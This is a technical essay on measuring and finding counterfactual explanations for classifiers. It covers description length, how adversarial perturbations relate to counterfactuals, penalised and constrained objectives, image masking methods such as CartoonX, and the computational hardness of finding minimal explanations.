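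Statisticians use the same correspondence when they penalise regression coefficients. *Regularizing Bayesian Predictive Regressions* (2016) pairs L2 penalties with Gaussian distributions and L1 penalties with Laplace distributions. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) stresses that an L2 penalty amounts to a prior assumption that every coefficient is centred at zero. For interventions, the matching assumption is that each feature probably stays close to its original value.

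A penalty implies a code, but this correspondence is not evidence that real changes follow the matching distribution. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) notes that the solutions of a penalised problem can depart substantially from the distribution behind the penalty, and that a wrong distribution can still give a good solution. For example, an L1 penalty can produce readable explanations even if people's incomes do not change according to a Laplace distribution.

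### The shortest program from x to x′

All these codes are special cases of a *conditional code length*, −log₂ P(x′|x). P(x′|x) is a probability distribution over changed inputs x′ that the sender and receiver agree on in advance for each original input x. The receiver already has x, so the message only has to describe the change.

The ideal form replaces the distribution with a programming language. K(x′|x) is the length of the shortest program that takes x as input and produces x′. If x is left unchanged, this length is close to zero. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* adds that running one program after another gives a program for the combined change, so the length for a two-step change is at most the sum of the lengths for its steps.

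*Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) uses photographs to show why the length of a program that turns one picture into another can measure similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel distance. A black-and-white print and its negative differ at every pixel, so they are as far apart as two pictures can be under a pixel-by-pixel distance. They still look alike, and a very short program turns one into the other. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right can also change many pixels while leaving it looking much the same.

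K(x′|x) is not symmetric. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) points out that a short program can erase any string, even a long random one that is not close to the empty string. Bennett and colleagues therefore define the distance between x and y as the larger of K(y|x) and K(x|y). They prove that, up to a constant, this distance never exceeds any other in a broad class, so strings that are close under any of those distances are also close under this one.

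An explanation has to describe only the change from x to x′, not the reverse, which makes erasure a problem. The instruction "Make the whole image black" is short and will change the label of many photographs, but it provides very little information about why the classifier gave the original label.

Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, propose a distance of this kind for the philosophical problem of which possible world is closest to ours. David Lewis had relied on an intuitive notion of similarity, which critics found too vague. Corrêa and de Oliveira instead divide the larger of the two conditional complexities by the complexity of the more complex world. They acknowledge that no algorithm can compute this distance in general, and that the space of all computable worlds is too large to search.

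One paper gives the example of a lottery that draws 71, 43, 66, 87 and 100 when Ana's ticket has 99 as its last number. It argues that all 252 alternatives for the last number are equally far from the actual result because no program can predict a fair draw. But describing a change to a known result is different from predicting the result. "Subtract one" turns 100 into 99, and in some languages this instruction is shorter than the eight bits needed to write an arbitrary new number, so whether Ana narrowly missed winning depends on the language used to describe the change.

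### Adversarial perturbations as a test case

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. In images, many of these changes are barely visible. They are a hard test for measures of size because they change the output but usually don't help a person understand why it changed.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. If a perturbation moves every value up or down by the same small amount, and the sender and receiver have agreed on that amount beforehand, describing the perturbation takes one bit per value, or 150,528 bits. That is far too long for anyone to read, so up to this point the penalty on length works well.

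A change to a single pixel takes far fewer bits to describe, about 40. Identifying which of the 50,176 pixels changed takes log₂ 50,176 = 15.6 bits, and giving its new colour takes 24 bits, at eight bits per value. Researchers have built attacks that change only one pixel, so a change with a short description can still be adversarial.

The instruction "replace the grass behind the cow with a sandy beach" has ten words and takes about 156 bits if each word comes from a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely words. That is almost four times as many bits as the one-pixel change takes, although most people would find the instruction a much better explanation. Writing out a new image value by value could take 1.2 million bits.

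The long perturbation can also have a short description if the receiver has the classifier. The *gradient* of a classifier's score gives, for each input value, the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. An attacker can use it to move every value in whichever direction pushes the image towards another label. If the receiver can compute the gradient, the sender only has to write "step along the sign of the gradient". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that gradient-based methods are common in research on attacks but rare in research on explanations, partly because they do not guarantee the closest change.

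| Change | What the receiver needs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every value up or down | the original image | 150,528 |
| One pixel | the original image | about 40 |
| New background, in ten words | an agreed image editor | about 156 |
| Step along the sign of the gradient | the classifier | about 109 |

The gradient instruction is seven words long, so it takes 109 bits. It can produce exactly the same image as the 150,528-bit description. But the instruction is the same for any image and any classifier that has a gradient, so the reader learns nothing from it about this particular image. The receiver's computer gets all the detail from the classifier, which the explanation was supposed to make understandable.

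If an intervention has a short description, few others can have one as short. The Kraft inequality, which Grünwald uses, implies that at most 2^L interventions can have codewords of L bits or fewer in a prefix code. A change with a short description is therefore less likely to have been tailored to the image after an unlimited search.

Even this guarantee is weak for a classifier that is easy to fool. There can be about a trillion interventions of 40 bits or fewer, so if one in a billion changed the label by accident, about a thousand would change it. A change with a short description also may not look small, be realistic or mean anything to a person. For example, turning an image black takes few bits to describe but changes the image enormously. Changing one pixel also has a short description and is a tiny change, but it may reveal only a flaw in the classifier.

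### How much the language can change the answer

A possible defence of description length is that the language should not matter much, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other. The *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov discovered independently, makes this precise. For any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x′|x) − K_B(x′|x)| ≤ c for every x and x′.

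The proof uses an interpreter. A program written in language A can run in language B if an interpreter for A, written in B, precedes it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x or x′. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the theorem to explanations and describes the difference as "a constant factor" that becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. The paper's formula and proof show that the constant is additive. This constant matters here because good explanations are simple. An extra 1,000 bits adds 0.1% to a million-bit description but makes a 40-bit description 26 times as long.

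The constant can also reverse a ranking. If c is 1,000, the theorem allows the one-pixel change to take 40 bits in language A and 1,040 in language B, while the new background takes 1,156 bits in A and 156 in B. Two languages are certain to agree on which of two changes is shorter only if the lengths differ by more than 2c in one of them, because switching languages changes each length by at most c and therefore the gap by at most 2c.

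Fixing the language in advance stops anyone from tailoring it so that a favourite explanation is only one bit long, but it does not show that the language is good.

Giving the receiver the classifier also changes the language. A receiver without the classifier would need to be sent the network before it could follow the gradient instruction. A network with ten million parameters at 16 bits each takes 160 million bits, far more than any of the changes in the table. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on how much the gradient instruction can shorten a description.

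### Choosing a language

Most methods describe changes in terms of pixels or other raw values, named features, the internal variables of a generative model, or ordinary sentences.

Pixels can describe any change to an image unambiguously. But the description is short for a one-pixel attack and long for an understandable change of background. Pixels suit an engineer looking for faults in a classifier better than someone who wants to know what in the image affected its output.

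Named features, such as income or property ownership, work well for forms because the recipient can usually read the change directly and a small number of features keeps descriptions short. However, the measured size of a change depends on how the form is designed. If income appears both as a monthly and as an annual figure, one pay rise counts as two changes. Changes to readable features can also be adversarial, as in Freiesleben's example of an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than she has.

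A generative model turns a short list of internal numbers, its *latent variables*, into a realistic image or record. Searching over these numbers makes it easier to find realistic changes, and a single latent variable may control something that no single pixel does. However, the code then depends on what the model learned, and a small change to a latent variable can be hard to put into words.

Ordinary sentences are the easiest for people to understand, and they can describe a new background as easily as a new hat. But they leave a lot out. Thousands of images fit "a sandy beach", so the result depends on the editor that carries out the instruction, and that editor may change the cow as well. Word counts also understate how complex a change is, as with the earlier instruction to make a person look older.

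The case for named features or sentences is stronger when the explanation is for a person, who has to decode it without a computer. Supplying the exact changed input alongside the sentence removes most of the ambiguity. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on patterns people can't see has good reason to search in pixels too.

### Are adversarial examples counterfactuals?

Methods for finding counterfactuals and methods for attacking classifiers often solve the same problem. They look for an input close to the original that gets a different output, and use a weight to balance closeness against the change in output. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same kind of thing.

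Wachter and colleagues call the smallest label-changing perturbation of an image "a counterfactual by a different name". But they note that most adversarial attacks make small changes to many variables instead of larger changes to a few, and that the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real ones. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the changes mean. On this view, a satisfying explanation of a deep network needs a way to interpret its hidden layers.

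Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not equivalent, using a hypothetical classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. The closest image to a given 3 that this classifier labels differently might be a similar-looking 9. This 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example, because the classifier labelled it correctly. Freiesleben therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that the classifier labels differently *and wrongly*. A counterfactual can have a right or wrong label, but it has to be as close as possible to the original.

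The thought experiment shows that the two concepts are not identical, but not how often the same input falls under both. Freiesleben thinks this happens often with images. Training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images with different labels are usually far apart. The closest input with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

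In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared counterfactual methods with adversarial attacks. For a linear score w·x + b, the smallest L2 change that raises the score by m is (m/‖w‖²)w. In the earlier example, w is (3, 4) and both m and ‖w‖² are 25, so the change is 3 units of A and 4 of B. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that Wachter and colleagues' method and the DeepFool attack both produce this change when given the same target score. They also proved that a counterfactual method and an attack that both search a generative model's latent variables have the same objective if they use the same model and may change every feature.

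They then tested the methods on data about income, bail and credit. For income and bail, they measured how closely pairs of methods agreed on which features to change most. The average rank correlations were 0.90 to 1.00 between counterfactual methods and attacks of the same type. Agreement was lower across types. For a neural network that predicted income, the correlations between a latent-variable method and two gradient-based attacks were 0.63 and 0.70.

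These results come only from experiments on tabular data that used L2 distance and allowed every feature to change. Wachter and colleagues recommend scaled L1 distance rather than L2 because it concentrates the change in fewer features. The most important limitation is that the comparison did not check whether the changed inputs had the wrong labels, which is what matters under Freiesleben's definition. Two algorithms can return the same input whether or not its label is wrong, and for a loan application, experts may not agree on the correct decision.

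Pawelczyk and colleagues are right that the same methods can search for counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but the two concepts differ, as Freiesleben argues. No penalty on the size of the change can distinguish them, because neither a distance nor a code length takes the correct label into account. Freiesleben doubts that a better distance would solve the problem for images, since many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, and any distance that matched human judgement would also be small between them.

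According to Freiesleben, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial examples by arguing that classifiers pick up patterns that predict the label well in the training data but that people do not use. If they are right, adversarial examples are harder to dismiss as explanations, because a perturbation that alters such a pattern accurately shows what the classifier relies on, even if nobody can read it. A language that gives every such perturbation a long description will produce more readable explanations, but it may also hide the real reason for the output.

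## Objectives that trade output change against length

A description length measures the size of an intervention but not its effect on the classifier. To compare interventions that differ in both, we can convert the effect into bits and add it to the length:

J(i) = L(i) − β log₂ P(target label | i(x)).

The best intervention is the one with the smallest J. The target label is the output we want the intervention to produce, such as "accept" for an applicant whom the bank refused. P(target label | i(x)) is the probability that the classifier gives this label to the changed input. When this probability is 1, the second term of J is zero, and each halving of the probability adds β bits. The trade-off weight β is therefore the number of extra bits of description an intervention can use to double the target's probability without increasing J.

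The loan classifier returns only a decision, so the probability is always 0 or 1 and the second term is either infinite or zero. The objective then selects the shortest intervention that produces the target label, whatever the value of β. For the refused woman, changing gender and changing ownership still tie. The value of β matters only when the classifier returns graded probabilities.

Suppose a classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.05 for the original input. Making no edit takes 0 bits to describe and leaves the probability at 0.05. Edit A takes 6 bits and raises it to 0.5, while edit B takes 12 bits and raises it to 0.98.

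| Intervention | L(i) | P(target) | −log₂ P | J at β = 1 | J at β = 4 | J at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 4.32 | 4.3 | 17.3 | 34.6 |
| edit A | 6 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| edit B | 12 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.2 |

Edit A is 6 bits longer than making no edit and raises P from 0.05 to 0.5, which lowers −log₂ P by 3.32. It therefore scores better than no edit when β exceeds 6/3.32, or about 1.8. Edit B is 6 bits longer than A and raises P to 0.98, which lowers −log₂ P by only another 0.97, so it scores better than A only when β exceeds about 6.2. The second gain is smaller because −log₂ P falls by 1 each time P doubles, and P doubles more than three times between 0.05 and 0.5 but slightly less than once between 0.5 and 0.98.

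### The objective as inference

With β = 1, minimising J means finding the most probable intervention given that the target label occurred. A code length of L(i) corresponds to a probability P(i) = 2^−L(i), which we can read as the probability, before seeing any output, that i is the change that took place. Substituting this into J gives

J(i) = −log₂ P(i) − log₂ P(target | i(x)) = −log₂ [P(i) · P(target | i(x))].

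By Bayes' rule,

P(i | target) = P(i) · P(target | i(x)) / P(target).

The denominator is the same for every intervention, so the intervention with the smallest J has the highest probability given the target.

In the example, lengths of 0, 6 and 12 bits correspond to probabilities of 1, 1/64 and 1/4,096, which add up to slightly more than 1. Lowering the probability of doing nothing to 0.984 fixes this and adds only 0.02 bits to its length. If the target label then occurs, the probability that nothing changed is 86%, compared with 14% for edit A and 0.4% for edit B. No change is the most probable explanation, even though the label has only a 5% chance of occurring without one, because the probability of edit A is only 1/64.

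This answer is sensible if the question is what probably happened, but useless to someone who wants to know what would make a difference. A larger β moves the objective towards the second question. When β is a whole number, minimising J gives the most probable intervention after the target label has occurred in each of β independent trials. After two occurrences, edit A is more probable than doing nothing. But most classifiers return the same probabilities every time, so these trials are imaginary, and probability theory does not determine what β should be.

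Generalised Bayesian inference avoids the imaginary trials by replacing the probability of the data with a function of any chosen loss. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies this method to counterfactuals and interprets the weight as the degree of tolerance an explanation permits, but someone still has to choose the weight.

The probabilistic reading also suggests drawing several interventions at random instead of returning only the best one. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) builds each counterfactual step by step, choosing a feature and then a change to it. It is trained to generate each counterfactual with probability proportional to a user-defined reward, so good alternatives appear often and the user can choose among them. With 2^−J as the reward and β = 1, the draws would follow the probabilities in the example, and 86% of them would change nothing. A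 practical reward therefore has to give much more weight to reaching the target.

### Penalties, constraints and the whole curve

The weight β sets a penalty, so a large enough gain in one term can outweigh a loss in the other. A constraint instead limits one term. We can look for the shortest intervention that gives the target label at least a certain probability, or for the highest probability within a certain number of bits. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) treats the smallest change that produces the target label as the classic definition of a counterfactual explanation, and the weighted sum as an alternative.

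The two forms can select different edits. Suppose a third edit, C, takes 10 bits and raises the probability to 0.6, and the classifier returns the target label only if its probability is above 0.5. Edit A brings the probability to exactly 0.5, so C is the shortest intervention that changes the decision. But no value of β selects C, because C has a smaller J than A only if β is above 15.2, and a smaller J than B only if β is below 2.8. If we plot −log₂ P against length, C lies above the straight line from A to B, and minimising a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line.

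A constraint that sets a minimum probability returns edit C when the minimum is 0.6 but edit B when it is 0.61, so the result depends heavily on the limit. Someone who saw only C would not learn that two more bits would make the target almost certain.

The safest option is to report the whole trade-off curve, which here has only four points: 5% for 0 bits, 50% for 6, 60% for 10 and 98% for 12. The reader can then choose a point without anyone having to justify a particular β. This takes more computation and gives the reader more to look at, so it suits an auditor better than someone who wants a single answer.

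Fixed weights are common in practice. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* attributes this to the difficulty of solving the constrained problem or optimising both terms together. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes the typical objective as a loss on the output plus λ times a penalty on the changed input. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single target label is −log P(target). This is the same quantity as in J, apart from the base of the logarithm. Here λ multiplies the penalty rather than the output term, so it corresponds to 1/β. Other methods multiply the output term by λ, so a large λ favours small changes in some papers and large ones in others.

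### The counterfactual loss

The method that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 attaches λ to the output. It looks for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the classifier's score, y′ is the target score and d is a distance, usually the L1 distance scaled by median absolute deviation (MAD). The maximisation over λ turns the penalty into a constraint. If the score misses the target at all, a larger λ makes the sum as large as we like, so only inputs that hit the target exactly have a finite value. In practice, the method solves for x′ with λ fixed, increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough.

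A simple example shows why λ has to increase. Suppose changing one feature by one MAD raises the score by 0.1, and the score starts 0.5 below its target. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the best change leaves a gap of 5/λ, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. At λ = 10 the gap is still 0.5, so the method changes nothing. At λ = 100 the gap is 0.05, and at λ = 1,000 it is 0.005.

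Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict the risk of diabetes from eight facts about women of Pima heritage, such as age and body mass index, and asked what changes would give a woman a risk score of 0.5. For one woman the answer was a two-hour insulin level of 154.3, and for another it was new glucose and insulin levels. Both answers gave a score of 0.51, slightly above the target.

The squared error also penalises overshooting. If the target score is 0.5, edit B's score of 0.98 gets a large penalty, whereas under J a score of 0.98 is better than 0.5. An exact target makes sense when the question is what would bring someone just to the threshold. If the explanation should still hold when the score varies slightly, a loss that rewards a margin is better.

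The search follows the gradient, so it can stop at a *local minimum*, an input that scores better than nearby inputs but not better than all others. Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result, and they suggest offering the others as alternative explanations. Gradient search can also give categorical features invalid values. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search twice, with race set to 0 and then to 1, and keeping the result closer to the original input.

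### Deleting parts of an image

For images, a search over all pixel values often ends in an adversarial perturbation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, allowed only deletions. Their intervention is a *mask* m that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is. A pixel with the value 0 loses its content, either through blurring or because noise or an average colour replaces it. The method looks for the smallest deletion that sharply lowers the score f_c of the class c that it is explaining:

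min over m: λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

Here Φ(x; m) is the image after deletion, and ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount the mask deletes. The objective has no target label because the aim is only to make the classifier stop recognising the object.

This penalty depends only on the deleted area, so a thousand scattered dots receive the same penalty as one patch of the same total area, even though the dots would take far more bits to describe. Fong and Vedaldi found that the simple objective often led to intricate masks that fooled the network. The mask for a photograph of a cup had swirls along the rim. The mask for another photograph placed sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised.

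They therefore added a second penalty and changed the score term:

min over m: λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_p^p + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x(· − τ); m))].

The λ₂ term, usually with p = 3, adds up how abruptly the mask changes around each pixel u, so it penalises intricate outlines. The last term averages the score over random shifts τ of up to three pixels, so the mask can't depend on precise alignment with the image. The method also optimises a coarse 28 × 28 mask and then enlarges it, which reduces the number of values to optimise from 50,176 to 784.

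Fong and Vedaldi justify these changes on the grounds that deletions should resemble natural ones. We can also see the changes as a switch to a description language in which a compact patch has a shorter description than a swirl. The area penalty alone cannot distinguish a patch from a swirl of the same area, whatever the value of λ.

The masks sometimes covered unexpected objects. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Deleting each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. After looking at some of the images with this label, Fong and Vedaldi suggested that the network had learned to associate spoons with the label because more of these images contained spoons than jars.

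*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) replaced the earlier penalty on mask area with a constraint because the terms of the objective were hard to balance. The method fixes the mask's area as a fraction of the image, then searches a set of smooth masks for the one that maximises the network's response to the preserved part. Repeating this for different areas gives the trade-off curve between area and response. The smallest area at which the response reaches a chosen level is informative because no smaller mask from the same set would be enough.

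### Limiting the number of changes

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *GRACE*, apply constraints to data in tables. For an input x, they look for the closest x′ that gets a different label, subject to three conditions:

- The set S of changed features has at most K members.
- No two features in S have a *symmetrical uncertainty* above a limit γ.
- Every new value is possible for its feature, so an age can't be negative.

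Symmetrical uncertainty measures how much information two features share, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each determines the other. The condition keeps redundant features out of an explanation. In a spam filter, for example, the frequencies of "!" and "!!!" carry much the same information, so including both would waste one of the explanation's K places.

The method is quick because it doesn't compare sets of features. It ranks the features by their likely influence on the label, removes those that overlap too much with higher-ranked ones, and tries to change the label by changing only the first feature. If that fails, it changes the first two, and so on up to K features. In one example, reducing a measure of the longest run of capital letters in an email from 158 to 1 changed its label from spam to not spam.

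Le and colleagues tested GRACE with two ways of ranking features, using K = 5 and γ = 0.5, on 11 datasets with between 5 and 216 features. GRACE changed about 2.5 features on average. In the dataset with 216 features, it changed fewer than three with the gradient-based ranking, while the DeepFool attack changed all 216. But only about 80% of GRACE's changed inputs got the intended label, so about one explanation in five was false. Allowing more changes raised the share that got the intended label.

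The fixed order can also make explanations longer than necessary. If changing only the third-ranked feature would change the label, GRACE would still try changing the first feature, then the first two, then all three. Le and colleagues also score an explanation as 0 if the label does not change, and otherwise as 1 divided by the number of changed features raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a label-changing edit to two features scores 1/2, as in Bertossi's measure of responsibility. Changing the third feature alone would score higher than changing all three, but the search never tests it.

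### Keeping the output while describing little of the input

Instead of asking for a small change that alters the output, we can ask which small part of the input is enough to keep it. Fong and Vedaldi define this version too, as the smallest part of an image that preserves the score:

min over m: λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The answers can differ in size. For the refused woman, changing either gender or ownership alters the decision, but guaranteeing the refusal requires holding both fixed.

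Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, based a precise version on rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can shrink if the receiver tolerates some error. In their version, the message is a set S of features that keep their values, and random values replace the rest to produce an input y. The error is the change in the classifier's score, not in the input. They define the *distortion* of S as

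D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where Φ is the score and E is the average over the random values. The rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε:

R(ε) = min{|S| : D(S) ≤ ε}.

For the loan classifier, let Φ be 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and let each value of an unfixed feature be equally likely. The distortion is then half the probability that the classifier accepts.

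| Features fixed at her values | Chance of acceptance | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| gender | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| ownership | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| employment | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| employment and gender | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| employment and ownership | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| gender and ownership | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Fixing a feature can therefore raise the distortion. Her job counts in her favour, so stating it makes the refusal harder to predict than stating nothing. Adding employment to gender also raises the distortion, from 1/8 to 1/4.

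When the error tolerance ε is 0, the explanation needs two features, so R(0) = 2. These are gender and ownership, which together form her sufficient reason. If ε is 1/8, one feature is enough. If ε is 3/16, the best explanation contains no features, because the bank refuses most random applicants anyway.

The distribution of the random values also affects which explanation is best. Suppose nine in ten applicants owned property. Fixing her gender alone would then leave a 45% chance of acceptance and a distortion of 0.225, while fixing only her lack of property would still give a distortion of 0.125. Ownership would become the best single-feature explanation, even though the classifier had not changed. An auditor looking for gender bias should therefore ask which distribution the explanation assumes.

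For images, Macdonald and colleagues replace the set S with a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature with score s_k becomes a mixture of its own value and a random one, in the proportions s_k and 1 − s_k. They then minimise

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

by gradient descent. To estimate the distortion, they approximate the values in each layer of the network with a Gaussian distribution and calculate its mean and variance in the next layer. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) uses the same distortion but limits the total of the scores to a chosen number k, which avoids having to choose λ.

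Li and Ji (2019), in *Neural Image Compression and Explanation*, use a mask of this kind to compress images. A network learns to mark as few pixels as possible, in smooth regions, while a classifier still recognises the image. The marked pixels keep their full resolution and the rest become coarse. This reduced files to about 0.6 times their original size, with similar classification accuracy. However, Li and Ji trained the classifier together with the masking network. The masks therefore show what is enough for a classifier that has adapted to them, which may differ from what an existing classifier uses.

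### Choosing what to keep with wavelets

Keeping only a few pixels tends to leave scattered dots that are hard to interpret. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to wavelet coefficients and calls the result CartoonX. Wavelets describe an image as a sum of patterns at different positions and scales. A few coarse patterns can cover a large smooth area, while a sharp edge requires many fine ones.

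Let h be the list of an image's k wavelet coefficients. A mask s keeps some of them and replaces the others with random values, and an inverse transform turns the result back into an image. The ideal version minimises the distortion while keeping at most ℓ coefficients. The practical version allows values between 0 and 1 and minimises

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁.

Apart from the choice of distortion measure, the formula is the same as for pixels. Only the description language has changed.

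The result looks like a simplified version of the original image. In a photograph of a sports car, the explanation blurs out some dogs and another car, so the network did not need those details to recognise the sports car. Sharp details remain only if they matter to the output, because each one uses many coefficients.

Kolek and colleagues tested CartoonX on 100 random images by ranking the wavelet coefficients by importance, keeping the top ones and randomising the rest. As more coefficients were kept, distortion fell faster for CartoonX than for the other methods, so it needed fewer coefficients to preserve the output. Its explanations also changed less with λ than those of the pixel version. Because CartoonX's objective directly rewards low distortion, these results show that its search works well with wavelet coefficients, but not that people understand its explanations better.

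Some examples depend on the viewer's interpretation. A network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX explanation he appears to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network may have associated his pose with babies, and babies with diapers, which is plausible but not proven by the image. They also show explanations that nobody could interpret, and note that the network's reasons may be uninterpretable there.

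The method fills gaps with simple random noise instead of using a generative model to fill them with realistic content. A generative model might always draw a car next to a traffic light, in which case the mask could leave out the car even if the classifier relied on it. Noise makes the explanation easier to interpret but produces images unlike any the classifier saw in training. The method took 45 seconds to explain an image that a common gradient-based method explained in half a second.

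### Why the best explanation is hard to find

Finding the smallest subset of features that preserves an output is difficult for two reasons. First, d features have 2^d subsets, or about 10^30 for 100 features. Second, for each subset, we need the probability that the label stays the same when the other features take random values while the features in the subset stay fixed. A subset is *δ-relevant* if this probability is at least δ.

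Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a yes answer. PP covers problems about whether most possibilities satisfy a condition. The search for a small δ-relevant set combines both kinds of problem, as NP^PP does. Researchers believe NP^PP is much harder than either NP or PP.

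If we only need to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall clearly short of it, we can estimate each probability by random sampling. But searching through the sets is still hard, even if we settle for an approximately smallest one. Macdonald and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000, while keeping every feature, which explains nothing, already guarantees a factor of 10,000.

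SAT is the famously hard problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The proof turns such a formula into a classifier that answers yes if the formula is satisfied or if a long list of extra features are all 1. Macdonald and colleagues then ask for an explanation of the classifier's yes on the input whose features are all 1.

1. If some combination satisfies the formula, fixing a fairly small set of features makes the formula almost certain to hold, so a short explanation exists.
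2. If no combination satisfies it, only the extra features can produce a yes, so an explanation has to fix nearly all of them.
3. The list of extra features can be long enough that even a rough estimate of the explanation's size reveals which case applies, and this would solve SAT.

These results concern the worst case, and nobody would build a loan classifier this way. They rule out an algorithm that is efficient for every classifier, but an algorithm could still be efficient for most classifiers in use.

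Artelt and colleagues surveyed how hard it is to find the smallest counterfactual change for different classifiers. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and a ReLU network is a common type of neural network.

| Classifier | Alone | Several combined |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | efficient | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | efficient | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete |

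NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems that are also in NP. Finding the closest counterfactual for a perceptron is easy, but it becomes NP-complete if the changed input must also pass a plausibility test performed by a ReLU network. The difficulty can also depend on how the size of a change is measured. For classifiers that copy the labels of the nearest known examples, the closest counterfactual with numerical features can be found efficiently under L2 distance, but finding it is NP-complete under L1.

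Artelt and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a value of the weighted objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best for inputs with yes-or-no features, where n is the size of the classifier and p is any polynomial. This holds even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

The factor can be this large partly because of the objective itself. When λ, the weight on the size of the change, is tiny, the best value is close to zero if some input produces the target exactly, and can be much larger if none does. Even a very poor approximation would then reveal whether such an input exists. A bank usually knows that one does, because it has the forms of applicants it accepted. Its harder question is how small the change can be. Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result on this for ReLU networks with n neurons, which shows that no efficient algorithm can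 guarantee an L1 distance much better than ln n times the smallest, unless P = NP. For a million neurons, ln n is about 14.

Most of these results assume features with a limited number of values. Artelt and colleagues call the question largely unexplored for numerical features, so it is often unknown how close gradient-based methods come to the optimum.

### What practical search gives up

Practical methods don't guarantee the shortest explanation. They can still ensure validity, because running the classifier once on the changed input shows whether it gets the target label. This makes it easy to detect when GRACE fails, but it is still hard to tell when its explanations are longer than necessary.

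Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonably good explanation instead of the best one. This is sensible for an applicant who wants one workable way to get a loan. It is riskier for an auditor, because a search that stops after finding a change of ownership may miss the equally short change of gender.

Another option is to use a simpler classifier or accept a weaker kind of minimality. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that deciding whether a small δ-relevant set exists is in NP for decision trees, because the probabilities are no longer hard to compute. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that an efficient algorithm can find a *locally minimal* set for decision trees and several other families of classifiers. Removing any single feature from such a set lowers the probability below δ.

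A locally minimal set can still be much too large, because fixing a feature can raise the distortion. Suppose two features each take the values a, b and c with equal probability, and a classifier outputs yes if both are a or neither is. For the input (a, a), fixing both features guarantees a yes. The probability of a yes is 1/3 if only one feature is fixed, but 5/9 if neither is. If δ is 1/2, the pair is locally minimal even though the empty set would suffice.

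Ignatiev and colleagues point out that logical simplification can shorten a list of closest counterfactuals, but only after the search has produced the whole list. Simplification therefore doesn't make the search faster.

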